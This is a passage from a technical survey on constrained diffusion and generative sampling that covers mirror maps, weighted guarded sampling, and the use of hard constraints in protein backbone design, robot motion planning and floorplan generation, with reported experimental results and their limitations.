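A mirror map, which stretches a convex set over the whole space, is one-to-one. No samples pile up, and the likelihood needs only a correction for the stretching:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |dz/dx|

For the interval from 0 to 1 and the map z = log(x/(1 − x)), the derivative is 1/(x(1 − x)), which is 4 at x = 0.5 and 101 at x = 0.99. Adding the logarithm of this derivative to the ordinary model's ELBO for z gives a valid bound for x. In several dimensions, the correction is the log-determinant of the map's Jacobian matrix. On a cube, this is a sum over the pixels, but for a general set the computation grows as the third power of the dimension.

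Lou and Ermon use the same change-of-variables formula to extend reflected diffusion beyond cubes. For three classes, their map turns a point (a, b) in the unit square into the probabilities a(1 − b) and b, and the third class gets the rest. Near b = 0.6, the map shrinks areas to 0.4 times their size, so the density is 2.5 times as high as at the corresponding point in the square.

Because a mirror map sends boundary points to infinity, the user has to spread pure black pixels over a small range just above zero. The narrower this range, the higher the density a good model can reach there, so likelihoods from two papers that treat black pixels differently aren't comparable. Computing the likelihood also requires an exact inverse of the map, so networks that only approximate a mirror map lose both the exact likelihood and the guarantee of validity.

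### Weights for guarded samples

A guard, which excludes every choice that would leave a requirement impossible to meet, can use the same kind of weights as masked text. At each pair of rooms, let Z be the total probability that the network gives to the allowed states. The guard draws state o with probability q(o)/Z, where q(o) is the network's probability. Multiplying over all pairs gives

guarded probability of G = p(G)/w, with w = Z₁·Z₂·…·Zₙ

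where p(G) is the network's own probability for the same order of decisions. The sampler knows every factor, so this probability is exact. It is never lower than p(G), because w is at most 1.

Multiplying the guarded probability by w gives back p(G). Weighting each guarded graph by w therefore gives the valid graphs in the right proportions, and the average weight estimates P(valid), with failed runs counted as zero. The guard must also be able to produce every valid graph, and it can, because each state on the way to a valid graph has at least that graph as a valid completion. Singh and colleagues prove both points.

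In the bathroom example, the network's probabilities were 0.89 for a hall door only, 0.10 for a bedroom door only and 0.01 for both. If the guard decides the hall door first, it adds one 90% of the time. The network then gives the required bedroom door a probability of 0.01/0.90, so the weight is 0.011. In the other 10% of runs, the network gives the bedroom door a probability of 1, so the weight is 1. The weighted shares are 0.9 × 0.011 = 0.01 for both doors and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the bedroom door alone. These are the correct proportions and add up to P(valid) = 0.11.

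Very uneven weights waste samples. The effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²

estimates how many equally weighted draws would give equally precise averages. With the hall door first, 100 guarded plans are worth about 12. If the guard decides the bedroom door first, every plan has the same weight, 0.11, and all 100 count in full.

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the effective sample size was 28% of the draws for the plain network and 80% for the network that also receives the status of each requirement. The formula for the weights was the same for both, so the improvement came from the network, which needed less correction because its input included what was still missing. The weights reduced the bias from 0.52 extra connections per plan to 0.026 for the plain network, and from 0.13 to −0.002 for the other.

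Guarded sampling took roughly 0.8 seconds per effective draw with the plain network and 0.4 with the status. Filtering, which needs no weights, took 0.06 and 0.31 seconds. These figures may not cover exactly the same cases, but filtering looks like the faster way to get the right distribution here. The weights are more useful when valid draws are so rare that the filter usually stops without finding one.

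The exact probability also holds only for one order of decisions. Singh and colleagues' generator picks the order at random, so the full likelihood of a graph is an average over all orders, which a user can only estimate by sampling some of them. Weighted averages don't need this estimate, because the order has the same distribution with and without the guard. They do need a guard that never blocks a state with a valid completion, because weighting can't recover graphs that are never generated.

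## Guarantees in use: proteins, robots and floorplans

A constrained sampler guarantees only that its own output satisfies the constraint, and that output is rarely the final product. A laboratory still has to make the protein, a robot has to follow the path, and a second program has to turn the room graph into a floorplan. The guarantee is more useful if the constraint covers what the user needs and still holds after these later steps.

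### Proteins that obey the rule but look wrong

*Constrained Diffusion for Protein Design with Hard Structural Constraints* adds exact rules to RFDiffusion, a diffusion model that designs protein backbones, the chains of atoms that give proteins their shape. In one task, the backbone must leave a pocket for a small molecule, so every atom must lie inside a box of 20 by 40 by 40 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) but outside a cone within it. None of 1,000 backbones from RFDiffusion alone met this rule.

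With PDM's scheme, which projects the noisy sample after every step, all the backbones met the rule but none was realistic. Many atoms ended up on the faces of the box and the cone, just as projecting a normal distribution piles up samples at the boundary. Adding correct bond lengths and angles to the rule might have prevented this, but the projector never converged with them included.

The protein team's replacement corrects the predicted clean backbone x̂ and then adds noise for the next step, as Predict-Project-Renoise does. The correction is a proximal update, which finds the x that minimises

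‖x − x̂‖² / (2η) + (λ/2)·dist(x)²

Here dist(x) is the distance from x to the valid set, η is larger when the prediction is less reliable, and λ is the weight of the rule. The solution lies a fraction λη/(1 + λη) of the way along the straight line from x̂ to the nearest valid point. If x̂ is 3 ångströms from the valid set and λη = 2, the update moves it by 2 ångströms. At the last step λη is infinite, so the update is a full projection.

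The second task involves PDZ domains, small protein modules that bind the tail ends of other proteins. The sampler has to design an extra domain that binds the tail from the other side through hydrogen bonds. Each bond must be 2.9 ± 0.2 ångströms long, and two angles must be within 10° of their ideal values. These global rules link parts far apart along the chain, while local rules fix the geometry between neighbouring atoms. Pulling a strand into place for the hydrogen bonds tends to distort its local geometry.

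The team therefore separates the two kinds of rule with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which keeps two copies of the backbone, y and z. One round has three operations:

1. Adjust y to satisfy the local rules, while keeping it close to the prediction and to z − u, where u starts at zero.
2. Adjust z to satisfy the global rules, while keeping it close to y + u.
3. Add the remaining difference y − z to u.

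Suppose the network predicts an atom at position 0 on a line, the hydrogen bond requires it to be at 3, and each round sets y to the midpoint between the prediction and z − u. In the first round, y stays at 0, z moves to 3 and u becomes −3. In the second round, z − u is 6, so y moves to 3 and matches z.

The sampler runs only one such round per sampling step. On one target, the share of usable backbones was 80% with one round, 70% with two and 41% with three. More rounds give the optimiser more influence relative to the network, and the required strands form less often.

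In the table, a valid backbone satisfies the task's rules, and a usable one is also realistic according to structure-checking software. The guided version of RFDiffusion runs 200 candidates together and favours those with smaller violations.

| | RFDiffusion | RFDiffusion, guided | Proximal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket, valid | 0% | 21.6% | 100% |
| Pocket, usable | 0% | 20.5% | 97.8% |
| Pocket, minutes per usable backbone | – | 142 | 98 |
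| PDZ, valid | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| PDZ, usable | 0% | 0% | 21.0% |
| PDZ, minutes per usable backbone | – | – | 935 |

On the PDZ task, three versions of RFDiffusion generated 93,000 backbones, none of them valid, so rejection sampling would have been impractical. The proximal method guarantees validity and did produce usable backbones, but 79% of its backbones were valid yet unrealistic, and each usable one took almost 16 hours on part of a GPU.

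The proximal method's advantage on the pocket task is smaller once sampling time is counted, because one draw takes about 96 minutes, compared with 29 for guidance. Guidance that also steers the backbone towards the centre of the box produced usable backbones in 24.2% of draws. If each of those draws also took 29 minutes, it would need about 121 minutes per usable backbone. The proximal method also uses both kinds of guidance, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the corrections.

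On this task, λη was infinite from the start and ADMM wasn't needed. The sampler fully projected every prediction, moving helices and sheets as rigid pieces and adjusting the flexible links between them to make up the rest of the change. The improvement over PDM probably comes from correcting the prediction instead of the noisy sample and from keeping the pieces rigid. It can't come from gentler corrections, because every projection was a full one.

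The whole evaluation used software, so it doesn't show whether the proteins would fold or bind.

### Robot plans that obey the physics

A robot can follow a plan only if its motors can take it from each planned state to the next. *DDAT* (Bouvier, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) enforces this rule for robots whose physics is known only through a simulator, a program that takes a state and a motor command and returns the next state. No formula gives the set of states such a robot can reach, so the projector has to explore that set by running the simulator.

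One projector for robot trajectories simulates every combination of minimum and maximum motor commands and treats the resulting states as the corners of a solid shape. It moves the planned next state to the nearest point of that shape, then repeats the process from there. The number of combinations doubles with each added motor, from 8 for a one-legged hopping robot with three motors to 4,096 for the four-legged Unitree GO2 with 12.

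Errors can also build up, because each correction starts from the previous one. In one example, the corrected path drifted far from the original, although a valid path lay close to it. When a foot hits the ground, the reachable set may not be convex, so the shape can include states that the robot can't reach.

A second projector avoids both the corners and the unreachable states. The diffusion model predicts motor commands along with the states, and the simulator runs the commands. A small network adjusts each command to reduce the gap between the simulated and the planned state. Every state in the finished plan comes from the simulator, so the plan obeys the simulated physics exactly. For the hopper, eight plans of 300 steps took 1 second with this projector, 28 seconds with the corner method and 0.2 seconds without projection. For the GO2, eight such plans took 8.7 seconds with this projector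 and 2.6 seconds without projection.

A plan can obey physics and still make a robot fall. Bouvier and colleagues also tested a version that runs the predicted commands without adjusting them. Its plans were all physically possible, but the hopper's survival rate in simulation was 13%, compared with 50% for the model without projection and 72% for the version with the adjustment. For a simulated quadcopter, the adjusted version raised survival from 65% to 87%.

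Early projections did harm here as well. The hopper's survival rate was 27% when the sampler projected at all five steps, compared with 63% for a single projection at the end and 65% when projections were phased in gradually at low noise. None of the quadcopter plans made it through a slalom course with projections at every step, while about 80% did with either of the later schedules. Unlike in image generation, intermediate projections didn't help, and neither did training with the projector.

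The test on a real GO2 used three plans from each model, and the robot walked each plan ten times without correcting its course. To succeed, it had to cross a line 3 metres ahead without falling or straying more than 1 metre to the side. It succeeded in 23 of 30 trials with projected plans and in 10 of 30 with plain ones. Repeating three plans gives weaker evidence than testing 30 different ones, but the difference in success rate is large.

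In simulation, both models had a survival rate of 100% on the GO2. The real robot still failed in 7 of 30 trials with plans that the simulator had certified step by step. Bouvier and colleagues attribute some of these failures to random variation in the hardware and list the assumption of a perfect simulator as a limitation.

### Valid plans and unsafe execution

The gap between plan and execution is easier to measure when a learned model supplies the motor commands. Zhang and colleagues' planner generates only states. A separate network, trained on recorded motion, predicts the command that moves the robot from each state to the next. The robot carries out the first command, and the planner starts again from the new state.

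In two simulated tasks, the constraint limits how fast one joint may turn. The table compares projection with a primal-dual method, which raises its multiplier for as long as the constraint is violated. It lists the total violation in the plans and during execution, and the computing time per sampling step for the hopper.

| | Hopper, planned | Hopper, executed | Swimmer, planned | Swimmer, executed | Seconds per step |
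|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.55 | 2.61 | 8.38 | 1.12 | 0.0026 |
| Projection | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Primal-dual | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.0027 |

Projected plans always satisfied the constraint, but the robots violated it when following them. On the swimmer, the primal-dual method's plans had small violations, but executing them produced about a thirtieth as much violation as executing the projected plans. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the primal-dual plans stay closer to the recorded motion, where the command network is more reliable. On the hopper, the difference between the two methods' executed violations was within the margin of error. Projection took about 340 times as long per sampling step.

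Zhang and colleagues reduce the gap by tightening the rule. If h(x) is the safety margin in state x, they require

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α)·h(current state)

With α = 0.2, a margin of 1 cannot shrink below 0.8 in one step, so the plan approaches the limit gradually and the command network has an easier task. On the hopper, this lowered the executed violation for projection from 0.42 to 0.29.

A constraint based on an obstacle's current position becomes outdated when the obstacle moves. In a task where one ball has to avoid another, the planner knows only the other ball's current position. Projection reduced the violation rate from 37.7% to 25.8%, and the primal-dual method reduced it to 2.2%.

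### Many robots

The number of constraints grows quickly when robots have to avoid one another. Ten robots form 45 pairs, so a plan with 100 time steps has 4,500 minimum-distance constraints, all nonconvex. *Simultaneous Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Projected Diffusion Models* reports that standard projected diffusion is ineffective even on simple instances, so it projects with an augmented Lagrangian method.

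*Multi-Agent Path Finding in Continuous Spaces with Projected Diffusion Models*, by Liang, Christopher and colleagues, tests the same approach on robots that have to swap places in narrow corridors. On two maps, the projected plans broke no constraints, while a plain diffusion model broke 34.6% and 15.8% of them and a guided one broke 1.0% and 5.3%. Even 1% is too many for a robot, because a plan with thousands of constraints would contain dozens of violations. The projected paths were also the shortest.

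These planners use every robot's position to plan all the paths together. When communication is limited, each robot has to plan for itself. Liang, Koenig and Fioretto (2026), in *Simulation-Informed Diffusion for Decentralized Multi-robot Motion Planning*, give each robot a constrained diffusion model that predicts nearby robots' paths and then plans a path that avoids them. Their system scaled to 108 robots and 160 obstacles.

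The guarantee then covers only the neighbours' predicted paths. If two robots of radius 0.5 metres must keep their centres 1 metre apart and the plan leaves 1.05, a neighbour that strays 0.1 metres from its predicted path can cause a collision. To limit this risk, each robot carries out only the first few steps of its plan, observes its surroundings again and replans. The predictions also assume that every robot knows its neighbours' destinations.

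### Floorplans after drawing

Singh and colleagues tested how well floorplans meet a user's requests when drawn from certified room graphs, which a solver or a guard has already checked against those requests. They retrained HouseDiffusion, a diffusion model that draws a floorplan from a room graph, on their own data and used it to draw each graph four times. They then converted every drawing back into a graph and checked the requests again. This conversion recovers at least 99.7% of the relations in real plans, so nearly all the failures come from the drawing step.

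Drawings made from certified graphs met all the user's requests in 46% to 50% of cases, depending on the certifier, compared with 26% for graphs that the plain network sampled without one. This gain is much smaller than the one certifiers brought on rare requests, measured on the graphs before drawing.

HouseDiffusion reproduced only 61% to 64% of the doors and passages in a certified graph. If it reproduced each one independently with a probability of 63%, it would satisfy a request that depends on two of them 40% of the time. HouseDiffusion never receives the requests, so it has no information about which doors they depend on, and it reproduced those doors barely more often than the others. When a drawing contained every room but didn't satisfy the requests, a missing door or passage was involved in about 90% of cases.

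The drawings broke the general rules more often. Only 21% to 26% met all four, one of which is that the home must be connected, even when the input was the graph of a real home. Singh and colleagues count a drawing as meeting the requests whether or not it also meets these rules, so at most about a quarter of the drawings met everything the certificate had covered.

Uncommon requests were harder to draw. On one of the two collections of plans, 78% to 82% of drawings made from certified graphs met the requests when at least half of the comparable training plans did, compared with 41% to 49% when none did. Most of this gap disappears after adjusting for the type of request, the number of openings and how unusual the graph is.

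Checking the drawings recovers much of the loss. Generating four drawings per home and keeping the first that meets the requests raises the share of homes with a passing plan from 47–50% to 82–85%. If the drawings passed or failed independently, the share would be about 93%, so some graphs must be consistently hard to draw. With sixteen drawings, the share reaches 98–99%.

This is rejection sampling on finished plans, and it works well only if the graph is correct. Drawing four plans per home from uncertified graphs produced a passing plan for only 46% of homes, about the same as drawing one from a certified graph. The check covers only the user's requests, so a passing plan can still have a room with no door.

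### Other recurring failures

A rule can be too loose or omit something the user needs. Examples include the protein pocket, the hopper's physics, and planarity for molecules, which almost every molecule satisfies anyway. Singh and colleagues' certificate doesn't cover room sizes, shapes or windows, so a certified home can have an unusably narrow kitchen.

Liang and colleagues point out in *Integration Matters* that the boundary of the valid set often has no explicit formula, and a program can only measure how badly a sample breaks the rule. The sampler then has gradients but no projector. This was the case in their bouncing-ball test, where guidance made the motion jittery. Bouvier and colleagues could build a projector without a formula because they could try any command in the simulator. For robots without a simulator, they suggest learning the physics from data, but the guarantee would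 then hold only for the learned physics.

Rules can also conflict with each other or with the problem, as they did in some of the floorplan requests. In those cases, the guard stops or reports that the request is impossible, and the solver can prove that no solution exists.

The protein sampler gives no such warning. Six of the 31 PDZ targets have very short tails or stiff building blocks that leave little room for the required bonds. The sampler still satisfied the bond rules every time, and only a separate realism check identified the bad designs. Up to 83% of backbones were usable on well-posed targets, compared with 21% overall.

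Solvers can also reach their iteration limit before finding a valid solution. In the multi-robot system of Liang, Koenig and Fioretto, the projector stops after 100 rounds if the largest violation is still above 10⁻⁵. The system keeps the path with the smallest violation and continues sampling. If the finished path is still invalid, the system identifies the robots involved, and they exchange messages and replan.

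When Singh and colleagues' repair program reaches its time limit, it returns the unrepaired graph, which their evaluation counts as a failure. An application that didn't check the program's output would pass that graph to the drawing stage as if it were certified.
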